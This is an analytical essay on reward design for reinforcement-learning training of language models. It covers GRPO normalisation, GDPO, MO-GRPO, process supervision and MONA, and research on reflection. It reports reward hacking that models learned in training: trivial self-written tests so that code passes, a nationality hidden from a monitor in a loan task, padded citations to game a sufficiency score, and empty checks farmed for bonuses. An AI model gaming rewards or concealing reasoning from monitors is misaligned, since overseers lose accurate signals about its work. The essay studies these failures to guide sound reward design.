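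This can push the model past the threshold. For example, a group of eight attempts at the easy question might include four with a working check (92% right) and four direct answers (95% right), with a bonus of 0.001 for the check. In about 58% of such groups, every attempt is right and the checked attempts score 2 higher than the direct ones. In the remaining groups, the direct answers tend to score higher because more of them are right. Averaged over all groups, the bonus adds about 1.17 to the check's lead, and the check's lower accuracy subtracts about 0.08. Training therefore pushes the model towards checking, the less accurate method, although the written reward favours the direct answer by 0.029.

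Without the division, the average gap would be exactly 0.001 − 0.03, and training would push in the opposite direction. Some algorithms, such as Dr. GRPO, leave the division out, but this also weakens the effect of small rewards that the designer wants the model to learn from.

### Normalising each reward separately

In *GDPO*, which presents a method from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticize the division for a different reason. With two attempts and two rewards of 0 or 1 each, GRPO gives the same pair of scores whether the attempts' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues argue that an attempt that earns both rewards should be reinforced more strongly than one that earns a single reward. GDPO therefore subtracts the average and divides by the spread for each reward separately, adds the results, and then rescales the scores across the whole batch of questions.

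The test task was tool calling, where the model has to choose the right function and fill in its parameters. The reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for following the required format was 0 or 1. The figures are averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
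| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unstable training. The amplification described above may also contribute. The format reward is small next to a correctness reward with a range of 6, but dividing by the spread gives it full weight in groups whose attempts are equally correct.

Normalising the correctness reward and the bonus separately makes it even harder to keep a small bonus's effect small, unless the weights are applied after normalisation. Without that later weighting, a right answer with the behaviour scores 2 in the half-right group, a wrong answer without it scores −2, and the other two kinds both score 0. A wrong answer with an empty check therefore scores the same as a right answer without a check, however small the bonus.

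GDPO allows for this by multiplying each *normalised* reward by its own weight. With a weight of 0.05 on the bonus, the behaviour is worth 0.1 both in the half-right group and in the group where every answer is right (before the rescaling across the batch). On the easy question, this is close to the 0.08 the check loses through lower accuracy, so the weight again has roughly the effect you would expect from its size.

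In practice, changing a reward's weight may affect behaviour less than the designer expects. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. They saw a clear change only at 0.25. They conclude that a model optimises mainly for the easier reward, almost regardless of the weights.

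The written reward alone could account for much of this. With a weight of *w* on length, a long answer is worthwhile only if the extra text raises the chance of being right by more than *w*. Extra text probably raises that chance by 50 percentage points on few questions, so lowering *w* from 1 to 0.5 would change the best choice on very few.

Paying the length reward only for right answers made a larger difference. The figures are for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

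| Length reward | Algorithm | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For right answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For right answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate and *w* at 1, a long answer is worthwhile whenever it more than doubles the chance of being right. A question where a long answer raises that chance from 10% to 25% meets this condition but not the ungated one, which is consistent with the rise in long answers. GDPO did better than GRPO in both pairs, but GRPO was slightly more accurate on several of the other maths benchmarks, so GDPO's lead was less regular than the paper's "consistently outperforms" suggests.

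### When the larger reward takes over

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) earlier proposed the same separate normalisation, without the rescaling across the batch. They prove that under GRPO, if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the final score equals that reward's spread divided by the spread of the total. Rewards that vary more therefore have more influence. If half the attempts in a group are correct, correctness has a spread of 0.5. A bonus of 0.05 that half the attempts earn has a spread of 0.025, so it has a twentieth of the influence. If correctness doesn't vary within the group, only the bonus affects the score.

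The MO-GRPO translation experiments used one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO to translate English into Japanese raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its outputs were simple English, which the Japanese readability formula scored highly. In the Chinese version of the task, the share of outputs in other languages rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not help. The share was 70.7%, since the reward with the larger spread still dominated the sum.

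But repairing the reward worked almost as well. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text that was not in Chinese, GRPO's share fell to 1.2%, and a language-model judge preferred its translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. They also found that scaling each reward by a fixed spread, measured beforehand, prevented the problem. That suggests the relative scale of the rewards mattered more than normalising within each group. A fixed scale also keeps a small bonus from growing when correctness stops varying.

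MO-GRPO gives every reward equal weight, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a problem when some rewards matter more than others. In a test where longer answers earned more from a quality reward but less from a second reward, training barely changed the models. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result for two conflicting goals of equal importance. But if a designer wanted correct answers and had added a bonus only to help, the same result would mean that the bonus had blocked the learning.

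Something similar may have happened in Verma's experiments, which normalised the parts of the search agent's reward separately in four sets of runs. (Verma also calls this method GDPO, for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, but it is not NVIDIA's GDPO.) None of the four sets did as well as the single gated reward. Verma says this was because the parts were correlated and the signal for correctness was diluted. An agent that searches more tends to ground its answers better but also to incur higher costs, so the separate scores partly cancelled.

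The second reason follows from Ichihara and colleagues' result. With five uncorrelated, equally weighted rewards, correctness accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the scores. Correlation alone seems a weaker explanation, because grounding and cost also conflict when a designer simply adds them.

Verma calls the result a clean negative, but one of the four versions crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory at about step 213, and Verma has no measured best score for two. The result is still a reason for caution about applying the method to many rewards at once. Liu and colleagues used two or three rewards, and Ichihara and colleagues note that they did not test three or more on a realistic task.

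### Whole attempts and single steps

In the usual form of group-relative training, every token in an attempt gets the same score. If the bonuses cancel, each attempt's total is its outcome reward plus a constant, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average. A cancelling bonus therefore changes neither the optimum nor the course of training.

The bonus has to cancel exactly, though. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9999 in a run that does not discount. With the 0.05 potential, the 400 tokens after a check lower the total by only 0.002. But if every answer in a group is right, that may be the only difference between attempts, and dividing by the spread turns it into full-sized scores.

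Other algorithms credit each step separately. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) begins its derivation by dropping the rewards that came before a step and keeping only those from the step onwards. The step cannot affect the earlier rewards, so they add the same amount to the credit of whichever token the model picks. Because the probabilities of the possible tokens always add up to 1, adding the same amount to every token's credit has no effect on average.

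As with progress rewards, bonuses that cancel then only subtract from the outcome the potential of the text before the step. This leaves the average update unchanged but can change the noise. If that potential is close to the chance of success from that text, the difference measures whether the attempt went better or worse than expected, and training takes fewer attempts to identify the steps that help.

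Many algorithms reduce the noise further with a *critic*, a model that predicts the return from each text. The shortest form of credit is the immediate reward plus the change in the critic's prediction. A common method, generalised advantage estimation, adds the same quantity from later steps, multiplied by a factor λ for each step of delay. It counts all later steps in full when λ = 1 and none of them when λ = 0. Shen and colleagues explain that short credit is less noisy but includes the critic's errors.

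Early in training, a bonus that cancels by the end of an attempt can still act like a flat bonus for every attempt with a check, even an empty one. Suppose the model receives 0.05 for completing a check and loses it when the attempt ends 400 tokens later. Until the critic learns to predict the deduction, the bonus adds about 0.05 × (1 − λ⁴⁰⁰) to the check's credit. This is zero at λ = 1, about 0.017 at λ = 0.999, and almost the full 0.05 at λ = 0.95.

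The critic eventually learns to lower its prediction by 0.05 as soon as a check appears, which offsets the bonus. By then the model may have learned to make empty checks, which the outcome reward does not discourage. Bahrpeyma lists learned critics and reward normalisation among the features of current systems that determine whether the classical guarantee still holds.

Short credit is also what makes a good potential useful, because the potential can register a bad step that an untrained critic would miss.

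### Withdrawing the bonus

A designer can also remove the bonus once the behaviour is common enough to tell from outcome rewards whether it helps. If the model runs a working check on 1% of its attempts at the hard question, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts include one. If it does so on 60% of attempts, nearly all groups include one.

*R1-Searcher* (2025) trained its search agent in two stages of this kind. The first trained the model to use a retrieval system effectively, and the second trained it to search during its reasoning to answer questions accurately. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the agent learned this without first imitating worked examples.

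R1-Searcher was still searching at the end of the second stage. *R1-Searcher++* (2025), the paper on its successor, reports that the finished R1-Searcher averaged about 2.2 to 2.6 searches per question, depending on the benchmark. It also reports 3.1 to 3.7 for Search-R1, an agent rewarded only for matching the reference answer exactly. Search evidently didn't need a separate first stage to become common or to last. Searching supplies facts that the model lacks, so the outcome reward favors it, just as that reward favors a working check on the hard question. The two agents differ in more than their rewards, so the counts don't show what the first stage contributed.

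Empty checks are a harder test, because the outcome reward neither supports nor discourages them. Whether they persist after the bonus ends depends partly on the drift penalty. In the earlier example, a bonus raised the optimal rate of empty checks from 1% to 60%. If the developer still measures drift from the original model after removing the bonus, the optimal rate returns to 1%, although the incentive to return is weak when β is small. If the developer instead measures drift from the model at the end of the first stage, the optimal rate stays at 60%.

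Fading the bonus out gradually does not work as intended with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When every answer in a group is right, bonuses of 0.05 and 0.001 produce the same scores, so training reinforces the behaviour just as strongly until the bonus reaches zero. To get a gradual fade, a designer has to apply the shrinking weight after the division, as GDPO allows, or leave the division out.

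## The case for paying for process, premise by premise

Designers who withdraw a bonus want the original optimum back, but others want to change it permanently because they care how a model reaches its answers as well as whether the answers are right. Their argument needs three premises: the outcome measure misses something that matters, some visible behaviour is a good sign of it, and that behaviour remains a good sign once the model earns reward for it. If all three hold, a designer can reasonably accept a new optimal policy, even one with somewhat lower measured accuracy.

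### Right answers reached by the wrong method

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for cases where models reach the right answer but skip the reasoning the question tests. The shortcuts include extending a pattern from a few cases, recalling a formula instead of deriving it, and guessing an answer that fits some of the conditions. Eleven models wrote 3,528 solutions to hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of three language models judged the method of each. The share of answers marked correct that the panel flagged for shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1. Across all solutions, right and wrong, the panel flagged 2.2% for textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

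On a test set labelled by human experts, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds. That is right for the test set, where the experts found shortcuts in 35% of solutions. But at the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions contained shortcuts, which may well be the case for the strongest models. The error rates must also vary with difficulty, since the panel flagged so few of the textbook solutions. The figures for strong models could therefore be too high or too low.

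Some of these shortcuts also do no harm. One question gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied primes together until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory that the question tests. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer is correct. An examiner learns little about the model's number theory from it, but someone who only needs the primes can still use the answer. A formula guessed from three cases is more worrying, because the next guess may be wrong and nobody will notice without an answer key.

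Ren and colleagues also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts, and let them decline to answer. As the instruction became stricter, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the share of answers that were both right and sound fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, about 4.8 came from shortcuts and 3.4 from sound solutions. On competition maths, one version of the instruction raised the share of right and sound answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some shortcuts had replaced reasoning that the models could do. A reward against shortcuts would probably have a similar trade-off, although training could also teach a model new derivations.

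### The older case for supervising process

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found the same gap on primary-school problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps, with fewer labels. Getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on steps or a scorer that imitated it. With that feedback, 3.4% of right answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

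Lightman and colleagues (2023) argued in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that step labels also lead to better answers. A scorer trained on human labels for each step picked a correct solution for 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% for a scorer trained on final answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, suggests that process supervision could be both more effective and better aligned than outcome supervision, but adds that nobody knows how far the result extends beyond maths. The scorers only chose among finished solutions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is trained against them.

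Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun, makes a more general argument. It points out that a developer has no outcomes to train on for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, so someone has to judge the work itself. It also claims that systems trained on outcomes may learn to game the outcome measures, eventually with catastrophic results.

One of its examples is an adviser on business decisions. An outcome-based adviser trains on returns and learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools, judges good in advance. The lack of outcomes is a strong reason to reward process in a thirty-year forecast, but that reason doesn't apply to maths training with a reliable answer key.

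### Approval without credit for results

According to a 2025 update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, this idea now also goes by the name MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, at Google DeepMind, give it a precise form. Ordinary training credits an action with its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

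immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate, before seeing any results, of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, which made the code easy to write. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate, high-quality tests. In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, led it to hide the applicant's nationality in the rewritten text, where a monitor could not spot it, and use it for the decision.

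MONA prevents such plans because the action that sets up the trick gets no credit for the later reward, just as first drafts in SCoRe got no credit for second drafts. Farquhar and colleagues found that the tricks can return if the overseer's approval depends on actual results, because the approval then gives the earlier action credit for the later reward.

MONA can change the optimal policy much more easily than a bonus can. Suppose a designer applies MONA to the invented example and treats the decision to check and the final answer as separate steps. The reward for the decision is then only the overseer's approval, so the 0.15 that a working check adds to accuracy on the hard question doesn't count. On the easy question, an ordinary bonus would have to exceed 0.03 to make a working check worthwhile. With MONA, the overseer only has to prefer checks slightly, and no later reward corrects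 that mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with MONA can still earn approval with a single bad action, such as flattering the user, and still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that its plan is good. They add that it won't learn good strategies the overseer can't recognise, and mention AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that experts at first took for a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they consider the risks too small to justify the possible loss of performance.

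### DeepSeek's objection

DeepSeek decided against step-scoring models when it trained R1, and gave three reasons in its report. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, a trained scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it uses more resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek accepts that such scorers are useful for ranking finished answers.

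Good reasoning can matter even if DeepSeek's doubts are justified. Those doubts are about how to recognise it, and whether a scorer can still do so after a model has trained against that scorer. The company still kept some process rewards, including R1's reward for reasoning in one language and a later reward for proof-writing models that graded their own work accurately.

### What a visible check tells us

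Most of the reflections that Kang and colleagues examined left the answer unchanged, so a check is weak evidence that the model will correct a mistake. They also tested whether a model learns to correct itself from examples of successful correction. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one attempt in which the model corrected a wrong answer and one in which it only confirmed a right answer. They mixed the two kinds of attempt in different proportions to make five training sets, and trained two models to imitate each set.

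| Share of examples with a correction | Llama: wrong answers corrected at the next try | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: wrong answers corrected at the next try | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Training on more examples of correction did not lead to more corrections or better accuracy. This training used imitation, so reinforcement learning could still give a different result.

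Reflection was useful in the training text, however. Kang and colleagues cut worked examples off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, while keeping total training tokens equal. Models trained on the longest version were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. The models' own reflections contributed only 0.3, although they took about 5,600 more tokens per attempt. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer examples show several routes to an answer. If so, the benefit came from learning from reflective text, and a bonus for writing such text might not have the same effect.

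In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 reasoning steps into 17 kinds, separating a simple look back from finding the cause of an error or changing strategy. The checks that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after answering corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. Another model, QwQ, wrote checks that corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of these checks repeated the earlier reasoning. Self-monitoring was more effective in a newer model, MiniMax-M2, so the finding may not hold for later systems.

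To see whether better reflection would help, Chen and colleagues took 62 attempts in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each attempt off after the wrong answer and asked the model to find the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers. Trying again without these instructions might have produced some of the same corrections.

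All 62 answers were wrong, but in normal use wrong answers aren't identified in advance. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 87.0% of the competition questions in the main dataset. If the fuller reflection corrected 69% of the wrong answers there but spoiled more than about 10% of the right ones, accuracy would fall. On the easier MATH questions, where the model was right 96.3% of the time, the limit would be under 3%. Chen and colleagues give no figures for what the same instruction does to right answers.

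### Difficulty and cause

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, counted reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm" in two models' answers to questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Wrong answers contained more of these words, and accuracy fell as the count rose. The researchers conclude that too much reflection leads to wrong answers. But the count also rose with the difficulty of the dataset, and difficulty alone could produce this pattern.

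In the invented example, suppose a model follows the best policy by running a working check only on the hard question. It writes ten reflection words on that question and two on the easy one. In a hundred attempts at each, it gets 25 answers wrong on the hard question and 5 on the easy one. The wrong answers then contain 8.7 reflection words on average and the right ones 5.5, even though the check raised accuracy on the hard question from 60% to 75%.

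Comparing attempts at the same question would remove this effect, but an attempt might still contain more "wait"s because it was already going badly. Measuring what the reflection itself does requires an intervention.

The choice of measure also affects the result. Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easier problems because they counted only what came after the first candidate answer. Yu and colleagues counted words throughout the response, and a model can write "wait" many times on a hard problem before it reaches any answer.

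Yu and colleagues then trained both models with a reward that was lower for right answers that were long or used many reflection words. The smaller model's answers became 53.1% shorter and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, while the larger model's became 35.0% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Deng and colleagues instead penalised too few reflection words, and accuracy also rose. Both results make sense if the best amount of reflection depends on the model and on the rest of the reward. However, Yu and colleagues also penalised length and compared their trained models with the same models before this training, so some of the gain may come from shorter responses or from ordinary training on right answers.

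### Forcing a model to reflect

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, intervened more directly. They recorded a model's internal activity just before it wrote "wait" and compared it with activity at similar points where no reflection followed. The difference gave them a direction they could strengthen or weaken while the model ran. They compared this method with adding the word "wait" to make the model continue. The table gives accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

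| Model | Unchanged | With "wait" added | With the direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 40.1% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 92.7% | 93.1% | 93.5% |

For Llama, adding the word more than doubled response length and lowered accuracy, while strengthening the internal direction raised accuracy by almost 14 points with a smaller increase in length. So the word is a poor substitute for whatever the direction represents, which may be broader than reflection, such as a general tendency to work things out in full.

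Here too, a stronger setting sometimes reduced accuracy. In a test on a smaller model, accuracy peaked at a low setting and then declined. On a set of hard science questions, strengthening the direction lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 16.2% to 14.8%.

Reflection also appears in models that never received a bonus for it. Zhu and colleagues found it in 0.6% of responses from a small Qwen model before any reasoning training. The rate rose to 18.6% when they gave that model another model's solution up to the point where it had written "wait". Nearly all responses from a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained reflection. This reflection can include empty checks, so a designer who finds empty checks after training with a bonus needs to compare against a run without the bonus before blaming it.

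### When the sign earns the reward

To test whether a sign of quality stays reliable once it is rewarded, an experimenter needs to know the true quality of the process throughout training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by using sets of rules that allow or block requests to a computer system. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, which gives 124,416 combinations. A program can check them all and find every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

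The model had to explain a decision by citing features. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to one of these smallest sets, with recall, the share of such a set that the model cited. It also deducts for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on this score, and on several worse scores of the kinds designers use in practice. They measured the true score throughout.

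One of the worse scores was sufficiency, which measures how far the cited features settle the decision. Adding irrelevant features doesn't lower it. Suppose three features matter, and the model has identified two with certainty and narrowed the third to four candidates. Citing only the two gives a true score of 0.80, while citing all six lowers the true score to 0.67 but earns full marks for sufficiency. A model rewarded for sufficiency should therefore cite everything that might matter.

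The model behaved this way. On rule sets it hadn't trained on, the sufficiency score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Over training, the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. Where the table has two scores, they come from separate runs.

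| Reward in training | True score afterwards | Steps without a training signal, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.731 | – |
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 |
| Right decision only | 0.714 | 137 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 26 |
| Exact score with 15% of citations misread | 0.678 and 0.648 | 0 and 0 |

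Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average, so rewarding the process worked when the measure was right. Rewarding only the decision taught the model almost nothing about reasons. The model stated the right decision in nearly every attempt, so the attempts in a group earned the same reward and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The true score's small fall to 0.714 is within the margin of error.

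The language-model judge did about as well as the exact score. That counts against DeepSeek's claim that a trained scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, although this was one short run with a small model.

### An audit before training

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these results without training anything. They wrote test explanations, some accurate, some incomplete and some with irrelevant features, and rated each with both the exact score and the score being tested. They then calculated how often the tested score was higher for the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. This error rate was 50% for the reward based only on the decision, the same as chance, 21% for sufficiency and 13% for recall.

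They also recorded whether a score tended to be too generous or too harsh. The loss in true score, compared with training on the exact score, was roughly proportional to

error rate × share of training steps with a signal.

It rose 2.3 times as steeply for generous scores as for harsh ones. This explains why the decision-only reward did so little damage despite its high error rate. Arunkumar and colleagues advise designers who must choose to prefer a score that is too harsh rather than too generous.

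This advice is weaker than it sounds. In the table, misreading 15% of citations (a harsh error on average) left the model about as badly off as rewarding sufficiency did. Misreading distorted the signal at every step, while rewarding sufficiency gave no signal at more than a third of its steps. A harsh score has a clearer advantage in that the designer can see the problem. Training reward was also low in the runs with misread citations, but it was close to perfect in the sufficiency runs.

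A designer could audit a detector for checks in the same way, by writing responses with working checks, empty checks and no checks, and seeing which earn the most. A bonus of 0.05 for every detected check would fail the audit, because fifty empty checks would earn more than one working check. But the audit covers only the tricks the designer thinks of, and few people would have included the emoji that Gao and colleagues' model learned to write as steps.

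### What did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and eight further configurations, including another model. Rewarding sufficiency again led to padding and did some damage in all ten runs, though in three of them the damage was within two standard errors of zero. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, much less than the 0.218 in the original experiment. They tested whether the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision or the amount of training explained the difference, but none did. The formula's constants did not carry over either, so it can rank scores by risk but can't predict how much harm they will do.

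The model's starting ability mattered in one comparison. With more initial practice, the second model's starting score rose from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage from rewarding sufficiency rose from 0.017 to 0.087. If this holds more widely, a small trial with a weak model could make a bad reward look safe. A repeat of the decision-only run also lost 0.094, about as much as the sufficiency run, so training with little signal can still do harm.

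Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the trained models on real access rules, and the padding persisted. The model trained on sufficiency cited nearly every relevant feature, but its precision was only 70%. It still had the highest combined score of any model, 0.779, compared with about 0.74 for those trained on the exact score, though the differences were within the margin of error. Arunkumar and colleagues say that the combined score hides the padding, but they treated the same kind of score as the truth in training. A program can compute such a score exactly, but people still have to decide how heavily to penalize an irrelevant reason.

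### Testing whether a check works

The simplest way to test a check is to remove it and compare accuracy over many attempts. Removing the working check lowers accuracy on the invented example's hard question from 75% to 60%, while removing an empty check leaves accuracy unchanged. With about 76 attempts with the working check and 76 without it, the 15-point gap is twice its standard error.

When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, accuracy fell by 5.8 points on the 2025 AIME and by 3.0 points on the easier MATH problems, so the text after that answer helped more on the harder set.

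A designer can get a clearer result from fewer attempts by giving the model wrong drafts to check. In the invented example, a working check corrects about 46% of wrong answers, so it would correct about nine of 20 wrong drafts, while an empty check would correct none. The designer also needs to include correct drafts, to see how many the check makes wrong. The drafts should come from the model itself, because a model that can correct others' drafts may not be able to correct its own.

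Another test alters the check instead of removing it. Chen and colleagues replaced individual reasoning steps with incompatible ones and let the model continue, to see whether it still reached the right answer. If it did, the original step was probably unnecessary. On ten questions, removing the steps that seemed unnecessary raised the average estimated necessity of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1.

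Altering an empty check can make it look useful, though. Suppose a model always writes "this is correct" without looking at its work. If the experimenter changes this to "this is wrong", the model may well change its answer, even though the original sentence contained no information. This shows only that the answer depends on the verdict. In a working check, the verdict should also depend on the work, and to test that, the experimenter has to put an error in the draft and see whether the verdict changes.

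If such a test became the reward, so that a check was rewarded only when removing it made the answer worse, a model could earn the bonus by making a deliberate mistake and letting the check fix it. Rewards for improving on a first draft have the same problem. A designer can avoid this by using the tests to decide whether to keep a bonus, repeating them during training, and leaving their results out of the reward.
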